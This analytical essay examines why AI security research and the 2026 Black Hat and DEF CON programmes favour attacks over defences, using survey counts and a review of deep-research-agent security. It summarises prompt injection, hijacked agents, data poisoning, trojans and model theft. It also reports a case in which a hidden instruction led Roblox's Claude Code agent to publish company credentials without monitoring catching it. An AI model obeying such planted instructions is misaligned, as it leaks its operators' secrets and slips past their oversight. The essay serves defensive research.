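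Most of the imbalance came from security venues, which had published 189 of the attack papers and 90 of the defence papers. AI venues were nearly even, with 332 attack papers and 297 defence papers. Among the main academic security conferences, the ratio ranged from about two attacks per defence at ACM CCS to three and a half at USENIX Security. NeurIPS, ICML, ICLR and AAAI all had more defences than attacks, but computer vision conferences had far more attacks. Zhang infers that security venues favour attacks. But researchers may also choose AI conferences for defences that change how a model learns, because reviewers there know more about training. The counts can't distinguish between these explanations.

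The size of the imbalance depends heavily on which reviews are included. One review, of attacks on models whose inner workings the attacker can't see, cites 172 attack papers and five defence papers. Another, of defences that come with mathematical guarantees, cites 19 attack papers and 162 defence papers. Counting duplicates, the 16 reviews together cite 1.4 attack papers for every defence paper. Dropping the review of attacks lowers the ratio to 1.1, and dropping the review of defences raises it to 1.9. Attack papers still outnumber defence papers in both cases, and the appendix shows that they do so in 12 of the 16 individual reviews.

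Reviews of the same subject can also disagree. Zhang examined a second set of 21 surveys, three of which were about jailbreaks. One cited 53 attacks and 30 defences, another 41 and 8, and the third 25 and 31. Zhang reports an average of 2.15 attacks per defence across the 15 surveys with usable figures for both, but averaging ratios exaggerates the imbalance. Two surveys of equal size, one citing four attacks per defence and the other four defences per attack, would be balanced overall, yet their ratios would average 2.1. Adding up the papers in the 15 surveys gives 627 attacks and 374 defences, a ratio of 1.7.

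The method also reveals little about recent years. Attacks pulled ahead around 2016, and the gap was widest in 2021. It seems to narrow after 2022, but reviews take a long time to write and publish, so they miss many of the newest papers. Much of the research on AI agents is probably too recent to appear in these counts.

### Why attacks are easier to publish

Published attacks could far outnumber published defences even if researchers put equal effort into both, because an attack has to work only once while a defence has to hold everywhere. Suppose a new attack has an independent 10% chance of working on each of ten systems. It has a 65% chance of working on at least one (1 − 0.9¹⁰ ≈ 0.65), which may be enough for a paper. A defence with an independent 90% chance of passing each of ten tests has only a 35% chance of passing them all (0.9¹⁰ ≈ 0.35).

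Defences can also cost more to build than attacks. Zhang gives the example of attacks that copy a model by measuring physical signals from the chip it runs on. Researchers can do this in a laboratory with ordinary equipment, but stopping it may require redesigning the chip. Some defences also interfere with each other. For example, a method that makes a model harder to fool may make it leak more private data. Every new AI product also gives researchers something new to attack and write a paper about.

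Published papers probably understate how much defensive work exists. Companies have good reasons to protect their models but few to explain how. In a review of how attackers steal models from phones and other devices, the researchers wrote that they were "not aware of industry defense solutions" for several of the threats. Such defences may exist inside companies, where outsiders can't count or test them.

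Zhang also considers the opposite view, that more work on attacks is right while researchers still don't understand the threats. A defence designed too early may protect against the wrong thing. Attack research can also show that a danger is smaller than people thought, as one of the 16 reviews did for attacks that reconstruct a model's training data. It can also expose defences that don't work, as Nasr and colleagues did, so the 518 defence papers may not all describe defences that work.

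Zhang replies that the gap should have narrowed as the field matured, but it widened during the main years of growth. This argument is fairly convincing for older subjects such as adversarial examples, where researchers have studied attacks for more than a decade. It is less convincing for the field as a whole, because new subjects keep appearing and could keep research overall tilted towards attacks even if every subject became more balanced with age.

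No one knows what the right ratio of attack papers to defence papers would be. One good defence may stop hundreds of attacks, so equal numbers aren't an obvious target, and Zhang doesn't ask for them. If existing defences are too slow or expensive to use, engineers who make them practical could do more good than researchers who publish new ones. Zhang accepts that this may be true in some areas, but argues that other people can't check or build on defences that companies keep private.

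### A newer subject with few defences

Research on newer AI products leans further towards attacks. *Security of Deep Research Agents* (Luo, Chen and colleagues, 2026) reviews 34 studies of systems that search the web and write answers or reports from what they find. These range from simpler AI search tools to products such as OpenAI's Deep Research, which may read hundreds of pages for one report. Eighteen of the studies mainly contributed attacks, six benchmarks, five measurements and five defences, a ratio of 3.6 attack studies to each defence study. Of the 34 studies, 29 first appeared in 2025 or later, and the emphasis on attacks fits the view that researchers start by mapping the threats.

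Nineteen of the studies (55.9%) used simulated or offline material, 11 (32.4%) used the live web, and the other four added controlled content to real search results. Offline tests are easier to repeat because live pages and search rankings keep changing. They are also safer, since a researcher can send a malicious file to their own account without affecting anyone else, while a false page on the public web may mislead anyone whose assistant finds it. Partly for this reason, none of the 34 studies tested from start to finish whether planted pages could corrupt a report from a commercial deep research product. Benchmarks don't fill this gap because they can't reproduce the whole web, and demonstrations on the live web could harm strangers.

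Luo and colleagues propose that researchers share frozen copies of web pages and a standard way to add false ones. That would make results comparable, although the frozen pages would still differ from the live web that a product's customers use.

Some dangers had received almost no attention. Only one study, the Agent-Fence benchmark, measured attacks that run up the victim's bill by making an agent do unnecessary work, and it rated them the riskiest type it tested. No study covered an attacker who controls a service the agent depends on, such as its search provider.

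The review also includes an experiment showing how a standard test can miss a danger. In 3,520 simulated research runs, the team tried an attack that contained no instructions to the AI. This attack made the attacker's choice the top recommendation in 16% to 28% of reports, while ordinary prompt injection had almost no effect. A benchmark that checks only whether an agent obeys hidden instructions would have rated these systems as safe. The team designed the attack to support its own argument about neglected threats and ran the test offline, so the rates may not carry over to real products.

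### What speakers covered in Las Vegas

Black Hat and DEF CON also lean towards attacks, although the counts are rougher. Rousseau (2026), in *AI Agents Take Center Stage at Black Hat USA 2026*, classed 35 of the 121 Briefings (29%) as relevant to AI security or to hacking with AI. The blog post appeared on the site of Straiker, a company that offers AI risk assessments and so benefits if the subject looks important. Black Hat (2026) announced "over 100" Briefings, which is consistent with 121, but gave no breakdown by subject, so the 29% depends on Rousseau's judgment of what was relevant.

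Rousseau named 29 of the talks. Sorted by main subject, using Rousseau's descriptions, they divide as follows:

| Main subject | Talks |
|---|---|
| Attacks on AI agents and assistants | 9 |
| AI that finds or exploits flaws in software | 7 |
| AI as a tool for defenders | 5 |
| Protection for AI systems | 4 |
| Attacks on the platforms that run AI | 2 |
| Policy and strategy | 2 |

Only 15 of these talks were about the security of AI systems themselves. Even if the six unnamed talks were also on that subject, the total would be 21 of 121, or 17%. The 29% is a fair measure of interest in AI at the conference, but it overstates the share of talks about flaws in AI products.

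Of those 15 talks, 11 were about attacks and four about protection, a ratio of 2.75. That is higher than the 2.1 in Zhang's security venues, but several talks could fit in either group, and moving two from attacks to protection would cut the ratio to 1.5. For example, a speaker from the browser maker Brave covered both attacks on AI browsers and ways to protect them.

A larger count suggests the tilt towards offence is growing. Semgrep's *Hacker Summer Camp 2026* (2026) compared the 2025 and 2026 programmes of Black Hat, DEF CON and BSidesLV, a smaller conference held in the same week. Talks about AI and offence rose from 23 to 47, while those about AI and defence fell from 19 to 17. Semgrep, a security company that sponsored all three events, classified talks by looking for offensive and defensive words. This method evidently left most AI talks out of both groups, since DEF CON alone had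 105 talks with AI as a main theme in 2025. The figures are therefore better evidence of a shift towards offence than of the number of talks on each side.

Counts based on programmes can also misrepresent what speakers said. Semgrep notes that abstracts are pitches to reviewers, and it found in transcripts of 556 talks from 2025 that speakers were generally sceptical on stage. Keynotes may also have a different balance from Briefings. The research and advisory company Forrester (2026) reported that David Weston, a Black Hat keynote speaker, urged companies to use programming languages that prevent common memory errors. The next day another speaker, Yan Shoshitaishvili, described rewriting important software in such a language and finding that the bugs did not disappear.

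### Which dangers each kind of evidence brings forward

Researchers are more likely to demonstrate an attack if they can get access to the product and an audience can see the effect. They are more likely to build a benchmark if a program can score the result and each attempt costs little. The table applies these tests to eight subjects. The second column is a count from the 29 talks that Rousseau named, and the last two are judgements.

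| Danger or problem | Black Hat talks (count) | Brought forward mainly by (judgement) | Main reason (judgement) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hijacked agents | 9 | Both | An audience can see the theft and a program can check for it |
| Harmful answers | 0 | Benchmarks | Testers can cheaply run long lists of requests |
| AI-run hacking | 7 | Both | A break-in is easy to show and to score |
| Poisoned training data | 0 | Benchmarks | Outsiders can poison small models but rarely commercial ones |
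| Stolen model weights | 0 | Neither | Outsiders can't test a company's internal security without permission |
| Supply-chain flaws | 1 | Demonstrations | The flaws involve real components from several suppliers |
| Fraud and deepfakes | 0 | Neither | The result depends on how people react |
| Defences that work | 4 | Benchmarks | It takes many attempts to show that attacks fail |

A zero means no named talk was mainly about the subject, though some touched on it. One talk, about a tool for detecting malicious add-ons to AI agents, counts under both supply-chain flaws and defences.

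#### Hijacked agents and AI-run hacking

These two dangers get the most attention because they can be both demonstrated at conferences and tested in benchmarks. At Black Hat, Netanel Rubin and Dan Avraham of Rein Security showed that they could take customer data from a large American retailer's AI shopping assistant and interfere with purchases. Benchmarks such as AgentDojo test the same type of failure with simulated tools. Criminals may not yet be attempting such attacks as often as this attention suggests, since searches of the public web had found few serious attempts by early 2026.

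According to Rousseau, a team from the Chinese company Tencent presented an AI system that had found more than 100 flaws in Chrome and Android. That is impressive evidence of what AI can do in heavily tested software, but the total doesn't show a success rate, as with the unplanted flaws in the AI Cyber Challenge. A benchmark such as CVE-Bench can measure a success rate, but only for flaws that people have already found.

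#### Harmful answers

Harmful answers suit benchmarks because testers can send a model hundreds of forbidden requests and use another model to grade the replies. They are harder to present on stage because the audience can't tell whether instructions for making a weapon would work, and a responsible speaker wouldn't show them in full. Bug bounties that exclude jailbreaks also give hackers less reason to work on them, though some still do, as the DEF CON contests of 2023 and 2024 showed.

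#### Poisoned data and stolen weights

The two worries Appel found among practitioners, corrupted training data and stolen models, are both hard for outsiders to study. A researcher can poison the data for a small model and measure what happens, but repeatedly training a leading commercial model would cost far too much. Poisoning is also awkward to demonstrate, since the harm may stay hidden until long after training.

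Academics have studied model stealing, with one survey in Zhang's count citing 76 papers on attacks and 36 on defences. But papers on the subject often concern copying a model by sending it questions or measuring the device that runs it. Someone could also steal the model itself by breaking into a company and taking the weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. Whether that is possible depends on the company's passwords, staff and networks, which a public benchmark can't cover.

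The zeros in the table describe one year's programme, and hackers do occasionally study these dangers. In 2024, researchers from Wiz showed that they could reach customers' private models and weights on Hugging Face and a similar service, Replicate, according to the newsletter tl;dr sec's list of more than 60 AI talks (2024). The same list includes talks on planting hidden behaviour in models.

#### Supply-chain flaws

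An AI product may depend on models, software and data from dozens of suppliers, and an attacker who corrupts one of them can reach many customers. Benchmarks usually simplify or omit these connections. None of the 34 studies that Luo and colleagues reviewed included an attacker of this kind.

Research on live systems is a better source. Virtualization Review's *Black Hat USA 2026 Research Roundup* (2026) reported that studies released around the conference documented poisoned software components and abuse of companies' AI infrastructure. One Black Hat talk described a real campaign in which attackers took over groups of computers used for AI work and made them infect others. The table of subjects lists the talk as an attack on a platform, but the campaign also shows how one piece of shared software can expose many organisations.

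#### Fraud and deepfakes

Forrester analysts who attended Black Hat wrote that human risk "barely registered" in the programme, and that neither did deepfakes or social engineering (tricking people into helping an attacker). This was an impression rather than a count, and Forrester's own analysts gave a talk on another subject. But none of the 29 named AI talks was mainly about fraud, and only one description mentions social engineering.

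The conference did have a Human Factors track, which Shostack (2026) recommended in *The Sessions I'm Genuinely Excited About at Black Hat 2026 (Adam's version)*, including its talks on security culture and contrarian thinking about AI. Other events that week may have covered fraud better. Semgrep's list of frequent speakers includes Fred Heiding, whose BSidesLV talk presented ScamBench, a way to measure the risk of AI-generated social engineering. Two years earlier, tl;dr sec listed five talks on phishing or disinformation across the three conferences.

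Fraud is hard to measure because the victim's decision is part of the attack. A program can score how well software distinguishes real recordings from fake ones, but that doesn't show whether an employee would send money after a convincing phone call. Testing that requires volunteers, ethical approval and a realistic situation, which make each attempt much more expensive than sending a prompt to a model. A convincing fake voice can still make a good demonstration, and one speaker showed a system for live voice scams in 2024. But the audience expects a trick, so its reaction is poor evidence of how an unsuspecting victim would behave.

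#### Defences that work

Demonstrations are a poor way to show that a defence works. If an attack fails on stage, the audience can't tell whether the defence was strong or the attack was weak. A benchmark can at least report many attempts, but it needs attackers who adapt to the defence. In the deep research review, 14 of the 34 studies tested a defence, but almost none tried attacks designed to beat it.

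However, speakers can also present measurements at a hacker conference. At Black Hat, the password-management company 1Password released a study of AI-written security patches, according to Forrester. Only 26% of the patches fully removed the flaw without changing the program's intended behaviour. More than half left a way to attack, created a new flaw or did both, and another 20% stopped the attack but changed the program's behaviour. An engineer who demonstrated one patch stopping one attack could have missed these problems.

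### Industry and academic priorities

Academics mainly need new, publishable results, while companies need their products to keep working and customers to keep buying them. These incentives help explain why the two groups produce different evidence about defences. Academics can describe a defence openly but may never have to run it for thousands of employees. Companies do run defences at that scale but often say little about them.

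Companies sometimes share this information at hacker conferences. At Black Hat in 2026, staff from the games company Roblox described the layers of protection they had built around Claude Code. According to Rousseau, they began this work after a hidden instruction led the agent to publish the company's credentials and their monitoring software did not detect it. Other companies can learn from that account even though it doesn't include a success rate. It also weakens the idea that defensive work is made public only at academic venues.

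Companies talk more about defences when they are selling them. Black Hat's 2026 programme included more than 120 sponsored sessions, and Semgrep found that the wording of such sessions leaned strongly towards defence. The event as a whole may therefore be more balanced between attack and defence than its Briefings, although sponsored speakers have a product to promote. The products don't necessarily fix problems, either. Schneier on Security's *Black Hat State of Security Vendors* (2026) included a complaint that tools which only tell customers how bad things are were "frustratingly plentiful".

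The two communities overlap more than their reputations suggest. In June 2026, Stanford Security Lab (2026) held a meeting with sessions on prompt injection and securing agents, both popular subjects at Black Hat. Johann Rehberger of Embrace The Red, the blog that had published flaws in Grok, gave a keynote. But the meeting also had a session on trojans, which are hidden behaviours that an attacker plants in a machine-learning model. None of the 29 named Black Hat talks was mainly about trojans. Academics may be freer to study a danger before anyone can show it in a commercial product.

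Both communities can overlook who is able to use a defence. Montenegro and Ashley (2026) wrote in *A Loud Floor and a Quiet Gap* that the week in Las Vegas left the question of "who gets protected" largely unsettled, and pointed to a gap between well-resourced organisations and everyone else. In the investigation of the Hugging Face break-in, for example, OpenAI reconstructed what its agents had done by searching an enormous volume of logs, and Forrester noted that most organisations lack the computing power to do the same. A high benchmark score or a successful demonstration of that method would not show whether a hospital or a small company could afford to use it.
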